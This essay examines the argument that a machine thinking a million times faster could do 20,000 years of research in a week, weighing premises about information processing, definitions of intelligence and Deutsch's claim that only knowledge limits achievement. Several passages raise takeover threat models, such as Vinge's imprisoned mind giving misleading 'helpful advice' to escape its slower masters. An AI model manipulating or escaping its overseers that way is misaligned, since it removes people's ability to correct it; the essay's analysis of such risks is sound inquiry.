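# Is intelligence information processing, and how fast could a machine outpace human science?

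## The argument that a machine could do 20,000 years of research in a week

The speed argument is that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than nerve cells, so a machine could think about a million times faster than people and would therefore advance science about that much faster. People who worry about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) use this argument to explain how a machine could get far ahead of its makers before they had time to react.

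Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, gave a short popular version of the argument in his June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He asked the audience to imagine a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Because its circuits are a million times faster than biochemical ones, he argued, it should think a million times faster than the people who built it. It would then do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work every week.

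A million weeks is about 19,200 years, which Harris rounds up to 20,000. Later in the talk, Harris applies the same factor of a million to a race between countries, turning a six-month lead into a lead of 500,000 years. These are calendar years of a whole team's work. As a count of labour, 20,000 years is a little low, because a team that works 2,000 hours a year would need about 84,000 years to do the hours of work that the machine does in one week without sleep.

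The factor of a million is much less certain than the multiplication. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used two factors in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a brain in software. At 10,000 times human speed it would write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers 10,000 as a cautious figure for hardware that already exists. The choice between the two factors makes a large difference:

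| Time that passes for people | Thinking time at 10,000 times | Thinking time at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 7 days | 1.9 years |
| One hour | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| Eight hours | 9 years | 913 years |
| One week | 192 years | 19,200 years |
| Six months | 5,000 years | 500,000 years |

### Four premises and a conclusion

Harris does list assumptions in the talk, but they support a different conclusion. There are three: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, people will go on improving their machines, and human beings do not stand anywhere near the peak of intelligence. From these Harris infers that people will eventually build something far more intelligent than themselves. The week of 20,000 years comes in as an illustration, to show that a machine could leave people behind through speed alone, without being any cleverer. A claim about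 the pace of science needs other premises:

1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems.
2. Within the laws of physics, only knowledge limits what an agent can achieve.
3. Machines can do a mind's processing about a million times faster than brains can.
4. Knowledge grows in proportion to processing.

Therefore machines would outpace human science by a factor of about a million.

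Harris never put the argument in this form. He states premises 1 and 3, while premise 2 comes from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the quantum theory of computation. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), a recorded conversation with Harris, Deutsch defends the view that anything the laws of nature do not forbid can be achieved with the right knowledge, and offers a short proof.

Premise 4 usually goes unstated. Bostrom came close to stating it in a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), where he wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. Even this claim is weaker than the argument requires, because a factor can be the main limit today and stop being the limit once there is a million times more of it.

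The claim about science depends on premises 1, 3 and 4. Premise 1 makes it possible for a machine to do a mind's work at all, premise 3 gives the factor by which the machine thinks faster, and premise 4 applies that factor to discovery. Premise 2 is needed only for the further conclusion that a lead in knowledge becomes a lead in power over the world, and that conclusion is why the argument frightens people.

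The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, and in particular on the word "proportion". If knowledge grew only with the square root of processing, a millionfold increase in thinking would speed up science a thousandfold, and the machine would do about 19 years of research in a week. That would still be astonishing, but it is far less than 20,000 years, and the first three premises are equally compatible with both figures.

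Deutsch, who supplies premise 2, rejects the conclusion. Harris put the argument to him by comparing the machines to teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents and so fit 20,000 years of scheming into a week. Deutsch granted the speed for the sake of argument but denied that the parents would be left behind. He argued that the machines would do one year of thinking, then 5,000, before they reached 20,000, and that after the first year people could still adopt their good ideas and argue them out of the bad ones.

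Harris objected that all this might happen within minutes or hours. The objection is fair on his numbers, since a machine that thinks a million times faster than people would do its first year's worth of thinking in 32 seconds. Deutsch replied that slower machines would come first, and that the same technology would yield add-ons for human brains, so people would speed up too.

The disagreement is about which technology will arrive first. Harris suspects that building a superhuman AI may be easier than learning to connect brains to one. Deutsch finds it implausible that the AI would come first, but when Harris pressed him, he agreed that no deep principle of computation or knowledge rules it out. Deutsch's reply is a forecast about engineering, and it is much weaker than the proof behind premise 2.

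### Information, computation and two kinds of speed

Deutsch describes information as something that is one way but could have been another. A red traffic light gives a driver information because it might have been green, but a light jammed on red gives none. The same information can take different physical forms. A shopping list is the same list on paper, in a phone's memory or read aloud. Knowledge is information that is true of the world and useful for changing it. On Deutsch's account, it can exist without anyone knowing it, so books and genes both contain knowledge.

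Computation is the rule-governed change of physical states that carry information. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill on an abacus is computing, because the beads stand for money and the shopkeeper slides them according to rules. "Information processing" in premise 1 means this, whether a brain or a computer does it. Sandberg (2018) concludes from this that a computation can go no faster than the physical system can change. An abacus, for example, is only as fast as the fingers that move its beads. Premise 3 relies on the same point about transistors and neurons.

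A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory. A phone is a universal computer and can act as a calculator, a map or a chess opponent depending on the program it runs, whereas a basic pocket calculator can only do arithmetic. Deutsch holds that human brains are universal too, so he concludes that an artificial mind can differ from a human one only in its speed, its memory and the quality of its knowledge. If he is right, speed is one of very few advantages a machine could have.

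But "speed" can mean either serial speed or throughput. Serial speed is how fast one mind or program completes steps that must follow one another. Throughput is the total work done per unit of time by all copies running in parallel. A supermarket that opens ten tills instead of one serves about ten times as many customers an hour, though no cashier scans any faster. *Superintelligence 5*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, uses the example of a web search. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds a fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at the same time find it only slightly sooner than one would.

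Harris's 20,000 years could describe work done in sequence or in parallel. A million ordinary research teams working side by side for one week would put in about 20,000 years of work. They would not discover what a single team could in 20,000 years, because many later discoveries depend on earlier ones. As Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also cites the software industry's saying that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month.

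Yudkowsky calls what the extra teams lack "serial causal depth", and computers have a great deal of it. If people had talked without a pause for the last 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would now be about a trillion remarks long. A 2013 processor performs about a hundred trillion steps in a day. Yudkowsky admits that each step is far simpler than a remark, so the comparison shows how many steps a computer can perform one after another in a day, but not how much thinking they amount to.

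### From Good's intelligence explosion to Harris's week

Harris credits the idea of a runaway machine to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. About half a century before the talk, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

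In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2016) explains why the process repeats. A machine that is better than people at design can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed that machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

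An intelligence explosion doesn't require the machine to be fast. Chalmers distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones and each round takes less time. If speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, the rounds last two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to four years. The speed argument assumes neither explosion, only one machine with a fixed speed advantage.

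Good had already expected the pulses in computers to be perhaps a million times faster than those in the brain, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. By Good's count, the human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, so a machine that attended to one neuron at a time would still be too slow by a factor of about 5,000. Good therefore thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", though one with reliable components might need fewer operations than the brain uses. On this reckoning, the machine would need all the extra speed of its parts to match the brain, and so would not think faster than a person.

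Later writers turned the figure into a claim about thought. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reasoned that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can try things out in their heads, and that machines running such trials at far higher speeds would bring a break just as large. (Vinge doubted that speed alone was the important part, and asked what a very fast dog would ever understand.) Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, did Harris's sum ten years before the talk and got 19,500 years to the week. Three years later Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and that a machine improving itself might reach radical superintelligence within weeks or even hours. Harris, who had read Bostrom's 2014 book with interest, first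 published the 20,000-year figure in a 2015 essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*

### How long people have to correct a mistake

All of these writers except Good link speed to danger, because speed leaves people less time to respond. People usually make a new technology safe by watching it go wrong and fixing it, which works as long as they can keep up with the damage. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to open the door, and three of those years would be about a minute and a half for the masters.

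Nuclear fission shows how much can depend on the rate alone. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite. Yudkowsky reports that each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, from the further decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same ratio of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken less than a second and a half.

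Yudkowsky warns that uranium is not intelligent and that the story is not an argument by analogy. It does separate two questions that the word "explosion" blurs, whether a process feeds on itself and whether anyone has time to stop it. Fermi also understood the pile well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, but Yudkowsky thinks nobody has a comparable understanding of how minds improve.

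Harris concludes that people have only "one chance to get the initial conditions right" with a machine that can change itself. That follows if the machine does 20,000 years of research in a week. But if it does only ten weeks of research in that time, the people in charge can read what it has produced, find the error and try again.

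## Whether intelligence is information processing

The speed argument starts from the premise that intelligence is information processing in physical systems. People who state this premise may mean any of three claims:

- Brains produce intelligence by processing information (the brain claim).
- Intelligence needs nothing besides processing, whatever material does it (the sufficiency claim).
- More processing is more intelligence (the quantity claim).

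The brain claim and the sufficiency claim together imply that machine intelligence is possible. If a brain gets its intelligence from processing, and processing is all that intelligence takes, then a computer that did the same processing would be intelligent too. But someone can accept both claims and still expect a machine that runs a million times faster to discover only a little more. Only the quantity claim concerns speed, and it doesn't follow from the other two, because intelligence could consist entirely of processing without doubling when the amount of processing doubles.

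Harris calls the premise "a little bit more than an assumption" because machines already outperform people at some narrow tasks, and human brains, which are only atoms, can think flexibly about many subjects. These facts are evidence that a thinking machine is possible, but not of how much more a faster one would achieve.

### Why many scientists think that brains compute

The computational theory of mind, named by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, holds that knowing, reasoning and having purposes are all forms of information processing. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker explains how each can be physical. Knowledge is a pattern in matter or energy that corresponds to some state of the world, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to the temperature. Reasoning is a physical operation that changes such patterns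 while preserving the correspondence. Purpose is control, in which a system compares the current state of things with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does.

Suppose someone knows that their keys are in either the coat or the bag, and then finds the coat empty. One pattern in the brain stands for "coat or bag" and another for "not the coat". Turning these into a pattern for "bag" is correct reasoning, because the keys are in the bag whenever the first two patterns are true. A few electronic switches can do the same. Since nothing in this account depends on nerve cells, people go from the claim that the brain's intelligence is information processing to the claim that the right information processing is enough for intelligence.

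Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, defends a bolder version in the book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). Agüera y Arcas means "the brain is a computer" literally, and holds that brains and language models are alike in that both predict what comes next.

The evidence for the sufficiency claim long consisted of brains and of programs that did one thing well, but it is now much better. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved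 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, but that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. So a good part of the reasoning must have happened in the machine.

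The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) so that AI systems could not succeed by recombining what they had read, as a sceptic might suspect Claude of doing. It is a set of small video games without words or instructions, and players have to work out the rules and the goal. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent in one of two set-ups, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to plan its moves.

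These results support the sufficiency claim directly, at least for mathematics and puzzles, because the machines only process information. They are weaker evidence that brains compute, since a computer could prove theorems by methods that no brain uses. Evidence for that claim has to come mostly from psychology and neuroscience.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known attack on the sufficiency claim in 1980. He imagined a clerk who reads no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The clerk matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the characters it gives in reply and passes them back. The replies look like the work of a fluent speaker, though the clerk understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than the clerk does, so running a program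 can never be enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Many critics reply that the clerk is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that any understanding would belong to the whole system of clerk, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the clerk could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and still understand no Chinese. The two sides have never settled this, partly because they disagree on what would count as evidence of understanding.

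The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) offer a better reply for a question about research output. In *Universal Intelligence*, they argue that if understanding makes a measurable difference to what a system can do, a good enough performance test will detect it, and if it makes no such difference, its absence doesn't matter in practice. The reply works even if Searle is right that the room might understand nothing, and it leaves open whether anything in there is conscious. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is just as valid if the machine that found it understood nothing. Searle's argument therefore threatens the sufficiency claim only for people who count understanding, in his sense, as part of intelligence.

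The Chinese room has no bearing on the quantity claim. Suppose the rulebook is a language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Each word of a reply then takes roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications. A clerk who did one a second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to write a word. (This is also a reason to distrust intuitions about the room, since people don't usually picture a clerk taking that long.) A clerk working a million times faster would finish a word in a little over two days, but would give the same replies and still know no Chinese.

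### The part that bodies play

Supporters of embodied cognition hold that thinking involves the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope with no motor and no computer. The swing of its legs replaces calculations that a control program would otherwise have to make. Similarly, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it seems to rise at a steady speed, without calculating where it will land. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that robots should keep looking at the world instead of building a detailed model of it in memory.

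This is mainly an objection to the brain claim, since it attributes part of intelligence to the legs and the ball. It also challenges the sufficiency claim, because if intelligence needs a body, a program on a server will lack something.

The reply is that bodies save processing and supply information, and that machines can get both benefits in other ways. The fielder's trick is still information processing, only with a simpler rule. A robot can have legs and cameras. A program can also think without a body, as Claude did when it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, Claude learned much of what it thinks with from text by people who had bodies, and that is a real concession to the objection.

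Unlike Searle's Chinese room argument, this objection, if correct, limits how fast a machine could think. A fielder whose brain ran a million times faster would still have to wait for the ball to come down. To the extent that thinking consists of acting and watching what happens, a faster processor will not speed it up.

### Fast machines that discover nothing

Machines that mine Bitcoin, a digital currency, are a counterexample to the plain form of the quantity claim. They do almost nothing but compute a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. They hash one number after another until a result happens to start with enough zeros. One machine can compute about 200 trillion hashes a second. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through the algorithm with pencil and paper and put his own speed at 0.67 hashes a day, so the machine is about 26 billion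 billion times faster than he was. Yet it could run for a century without learning anything about the world or even getting better at hashing.

People who say that intelligence is information processing mean processing of the right kind, not hashing. This qualification changes the claim a great deal, because intelligence then depends on which processing a machine does, and we can learn little from the amount alone. The same is true of AI systems that reason. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3, compares performance with cost and finds systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differs more than a thousandfold.

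Ned Block, another philosopher, described the opposite case in 1981. His machine holds an enormous table with a sensible reply to anything a person could say at each point in a conversation. It would pass as a person, even though it only looks up each reply and prints it, which takes almost no processing.

Nobody could build such a table, because it would need too many entries. Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English text well enough to leave only about one bit of uncertainty per character. At that rate, there are about 2^1000 plausible texts of 1,000 characters, a number with 302 digits. Even a table covering texts of only 270 characters would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which has roughly 10^80.

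Block wanted to show that good answers do not prove intelligence, because how a system arrives at them also matters. If anything, this supports the brain claim, since the table lacks processing. A defender of the quantity claim can also point out that somebody had to work out all the replies, so the processing took place before the conversation began. That is a good answer, but it creates a difficulty for the speed argument. If the thinking is already in the table, a table that responds a million times faster returns the same replies sooner but can't return a discovery that its makers had not made.

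Harris's argument needs premise 4, that a million times more of the same good thinking yields about a million times more knowledge. No definition of intelligence can establish that premise. The argument doesn't need the quantity claim in its plain form, because the machine in the talk is no cleverer than a team at Stanford. Its processing is therefore of the right kind by assumption, and only its speed differs.

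### Two formal definitions, and where time enters them

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence precisely enough to use in calculations. Two of the most developed definitions leave out thinking time. If they included it, a faster machine would be more intelligent by definition.

Legg and Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent and an environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. An environment might be the game of chess, or something as simple as a device that pays the agent whenever it switches between "up" and "down". The agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of these values over all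 computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the agent's value in it. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a formula with a fourth power in it fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An intelligent agent should bet on 10, and the weights give higher scores to agents that make such bets. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and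 good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that no program can compute K exactly, so anyone who wants an agent's score has to approximate it.

The weights have a large effect on the score. With a simple environment of 3 bits and a complicated game of 20 bits, a specialist that earns the full reward in the game and nothing in the simple environment scores about one millionth. A beginner that earns half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the game scores one sixteenth, about 65,000 times as much.

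Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, is such a specialist. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but a change in the rules of chess would have made it useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one.

The formula has no term for the agent's thinking time. The environment waits for the agent's move, so an agent that takes a microsecond gets the same score as one that takes a century if they choose the same actions. Legg and Hutter defend this, calling limits on computing resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition. They give the example of a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, which nobody would call more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

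Other researchers include time in their definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, who defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. By that definition, a faster machine may well count as more intelligent, but how many more discoveries it would make is still an open question.

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, starts somewhere else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, a system's score on one task is:

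task value × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had from the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received in training. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution the system has to find beyond what its design and training contain.

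Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 2 for the first system (0.6/0.3) and 1 for the second (0.6/0.6), so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. It scores higher because it needed less information, even if it took a year longer to learn.

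The two definitions disagree about Block's table. Legg and Hutter would give a big enough table a very high score, and they say they do not care how inefficient it is. Chollet's formula gives it zero because the table contains the whole solution from the start, so the generalization difficulty is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, warns that the tests that go with Chollet's definition may measure skill at one kind of abstract puzzle instead of intelligence in general.

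Neither of the two definitions counts thinking time. Chollet lists computing, time and energy as further kinds of efficiency that someone could add to the formula, but leaves them out. ARC-AGI-3, the test that grew out of Chollet's definition, also ignores thinking time. Its score depends on the number of moves a player makes, not on the reasoning between them. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, but this doesn't show how long it thought before each move.

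So running the same program a million times faster would not change its intelligence under either definition, unless the program used the extra steps to choose better actions or to learn from less information. ARC Prize tested something close to this by running GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. In one set-up the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while in the other it also kept its earlier reasoning.

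| Reasoning effort | Notes only: score and cost | Earlier reasoning kept: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With notes only, more effort clearly raised the score. It also lowered the cost, because a model that thought harder about each move needed fewer moves and so generated less text in total. The best score with notes only came from the cheapest run. When the model kept its earlier reasoning, extra effort made no consistent difference. At medium effort, keeping that reasoning raised the score by about 60 percentage points compared with notes only. Thinking harder can therefore make a system more capable, but the total amount of processing is a poor guide to how capable it is.

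### Pinker's objection to the speed argument

Accepting the computational theory of mind doesn't require accepting the speed argument. Pinker accepts the theory in full and regards AI as proof of it, but in the same essay he rejects the idea that a machine will escape human control because it thinks millions of times faster than people. He argues that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, "not by running an algorithm faster and faster". Two further views support this: that intelligence is a collection of separate tools, and that learning about the world can go no faster than events in it.

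Parts of the essay are out of date. Pinker described AI systems as confined to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning, which is no longer true. His objection to the speed argument doesn't depend on that description and is compatible with everything Claude and GPT-6 Astra have done since.

Pinker's objection is too broad, though. Mathematicians don't test a proof against the physical world. Alpöge and Claude found their proof without a laboratory, and programs confirmed it by running algorithms. In mathematics, processing can produce new knowledge without experiments, so the objection applies only to sciences where scientists must test theories against observation.

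## Whether knowledge is the only limit on what an agent can achieve

Premise 2 of the speed argument is that, within the laws of physics, only knowledge limits what an agent can achieve. If this premise is false, a machine could gain a lead in research without gaining a lead in power. The best-known argument for the premise is Deutsch's proof.

### What Deutsch means by knowledge

Deutsch holds that knowledge, besides being true and useful, tends to last. He gave Harris the example of a scientist who throws away most pages of speculation but keeps and publishes a page with real knowledge on it, which other scientists then study. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) defines knowledge in these terms, as information that, once it has a physical form in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to stay in physical form. It survives criticism, testing and random noise. A gene fits the definition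 because it helps build an organism that copies the gene.

The same paper uses the puzzle of the ship of Theseus. The Athenians preserved the ship as a monument and replaced each plank as it rotted, until none of the original wood was left. The repairers also died, and others took over. Only information lasted throughout, in the form of the ship's plan and the ideas that made each generation want to keep repairing it. Deutsch calls such information a constructor, meaning anything that can change other things and keep its ability to do so again, as a catalyst does.

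A superstition can also last for centuries by causing people to repeat it. Deutsch's definition excludes it only if "surviving criticism" means people have seriously tried to refute it. The definition is otherwise very broad. Knowledge need not be in words, and Deutsch says people can have it without knowing that they do.

### The proof

Deutsch published the proof in the book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage that *Travelling at the speed of light*, a short newsletter essay, reprints. He starts by sorting all conceivable changes to physical objects into three groups. Some never happen because a law of nature forbids them, such as communication faster than light. Others happen by themselves, as when hydrogen collects into stars. The rest happen only when the necessary knowledge is present, as when a tree's genes turn air and water into wood or engineers turn raw materials into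 a radio telescope. The proof is meant to show that there is no fourth group, of changes that no law forbids but that no knowledge could bring about:

1. Suppose that technology could never bring about a certain change, whatever knowledge people applied.
2. This failure would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
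5. So a law of nature forbids the change.

Anything the laws of nature do not forbid is therefore achievable, given the right knowledge. Deutsch calls this the "momentous dichotomy". *Constructor theory of time* (2025), a later paper in the same research programme, repeats that there is no third option besides possible and impossible.

Deutsch uses the example of leaving the solar system. If people could never do it, whatever they learned, some law of nature would have to prevent it, perhaps by setting a limit at 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun that nothing could cross. No known law sets such a limit. Deutsch admits that an undiscovered law might, but he compares suspecting this to a creationist suspecting that the Earth began 6,000 years ago, since nothing supports either idea.

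The proof is useful in arguments about technology because anyone who calls a technology impossible then has to name the law that forbids it, or at least give a reason to expect such a law. Deutsch notes that people have disputed whether controlled fusion, immortality and the universal quantum computer are possible, as they once did with aeroplanes and nuclear power.

### Whether the proof is a tautology

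Harris wondered whether the proof was a trick of language, like the medieval argument that God must exist because a perfect being that exists is more perfect than one that doesn't. He said the same reasoning would prove that the most perfect possible chocolate mousse exists. Deutsch replied that the argument about God assumes its conclusion by treating existence as part of perfection. In his own argument, he explains that if the dichotomy were false, there would be laws of nature that explain nothing, or the universe would be under supernatural control.

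Harris's worry is partly justified. The 2012 paper defines a task as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it. "Possible" therefore means "not forbidden", so one half of the dichotomy is true by definition. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic but critical essay, raises the similar doubt that "We can solve any problem if we know how" sounds like "if we know how, we know how". It answers that Deutsch is denying that there are any barriers besides the laws of physics.

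That answer works as long as "law of nature" means something narrower than "whatever always happens". Suppose every spacecraft stopped at the same distance from the Sun for no reason. If that could happen, Deutsch would be wrong, so his claim rules something out. But if physicists could call the stopping itself a law, no observation could count against his claim.

### Whether every regularity has an explanation

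The third step of the proof is therefore the important one. Accidental regularities don't refute it, because the proof concerns only obstacles that would remain whatever anyone knew. For example, there is probably no solid gold ball a mile wide anywhere in the universe, but no law forbids one. Deutsch likewise allows that a task nobody ever performs may still be possible, since the fact that nobody performs it may be only an accident. Something can therefore be achievable and never happen.

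A harder case is a regularity that holds everywhere and has no explanation. Deutsch thinks that believing in one amounts to believing in the supernatural. According to Fallible Pieces, he also argues that things people could never understand would affect things they do understand, so if any knowledge were out of reach, all of it would be. This second argument is unconvincing. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses of the Moon without any idea of gravity, so people can know much about something without knowing what explains it.

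Some philosophers hold that laws of nature are only summaries of what happens, and they can reject the third step. Deutsch says that his theory is incompatible with their view. But rejecting the step does little to weaken premise 2. If an unexplained regularity stopped everyone, whatever they knew, people would have to live with it as they live with the speed of light. Whether they called it a law or a brute fact, no ordinary shortage of skill or ingenuity would be a permanent barrier.

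### Two surgeons on an island without metal

Harris then looked for a counterexample. He imagined that he and Deutsch were surgeons on an island with a friend who had appendicitis. They knew everything about removing an appendix, but they had no instruments, and everything on the island was as soft as cheese. No law of nature forbids removing an appendix, and the surgeons had the knowledge to do it, but they still couldn't operate.

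Deutsch conceded that if the friend's island has no metal, it could easily be that no knowledge would save him there. But he counted this as a restriction that the laws of physics impose on people because of where and when they are. The speed of light similarly prevents anyone on Earth from reaching the nearest star within a year, though someone who started close enough to it could.

The proof still holds because Deutsch included these conditions in it. In the book, the dichotomy applies to any change that someone is to make "in a given time with given resources", so the laws of nature forbid saving the friend this week with what is on the island. The 2012 paper instead treats a shortage of knowledge or wealth as only a "parochial" obstacle, and a task blocked by such an obstacle is still possible. The surgeons' task therefore counts as possible in the paper, but this doesn't improve the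 friend's chances.

Premise 2 says that *only* knowledge limits an agent. That is false of the surgeons and, by Deutsch's own account, of anyone who has a deadline or a limited stock of materials. In his paper, he calls a task "pharaonic" if it includes building the equipment and finding the materials for it, after the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for making bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. Most of what a newly built machine might attempt in the world would be pharaonic.

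Deutsch can fairly reply that knowledge often makes up for missing resources, because people who seem short of materials often don't know what they could do with the ones they have. Doctors now treat many cases of appendicitis with antibiotics alone, so the lack of metal is fatal only if surgery is the only known cure. Glassmakers coloured glass with uranium for about a century before physicists discovered that it could power a city.

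Deutsch's most ambitious example, which Harris asked him to explain, is a thought experiment from his book. It starts with a cube of intergalactic space as large as the solar system, containing almost nothing but stray hydrogen atoms. A universal constructor, a machine that can make anything that can be made, given the right program, arrives in the cube. It sweeps up the hydrogen, turns some of it into heavier elements, builds a space station from them and eventually starts a civilization. Somebody still has to send the machine. Deutsch says that the cube needs knowledge "instantiated in something", and no such machine exists yet.

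In the 2012 paper, he defines wealth as the set of changes that someone could bring about without creating new knowledge. He writes that wealth has always been mostly knowledge, though the fixed installations for harnessing natural resources have limited it, and that it will consist almost entirely of knowledge once universal constructors exist. Premise 2 is therefore closer to a forecast about a world with such machines than to a description of the present one.

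Even then, some tasks would still require a minimum amount of energy. Deutsch discusses turning hydrogen into gold, which takes at least the energy equivalent of the added mass, however skilled the agent. Making a kilogram of gold from half a kilogram of hydrogen would take at least 12.5 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity Britain uses in two weeks. Better knowledge could bring the energy used closer to this minimum but never below it.

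Harris's machine would be subject to the same limits. If it did 20,000 years of research in a week, it would end the week with only the equipment, materials and energy it started with, plus whatever it had obtained or built since. Its knowledge might help it obtain a great deal, for instance by persuading people to work for it, but how much would depend on what was within reach.

### What is achievable and how soon

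The proof also concerns only what people could do if they already had the right knowledge. It leaves out the time and effort an agent would need to find that knowledge. Deutsch believes the search can always succeed eventually. In the journalist John Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he says that only the laws of physics can permanently prevent the creation of knowledge. But he doesn't estimate how long the search would take.

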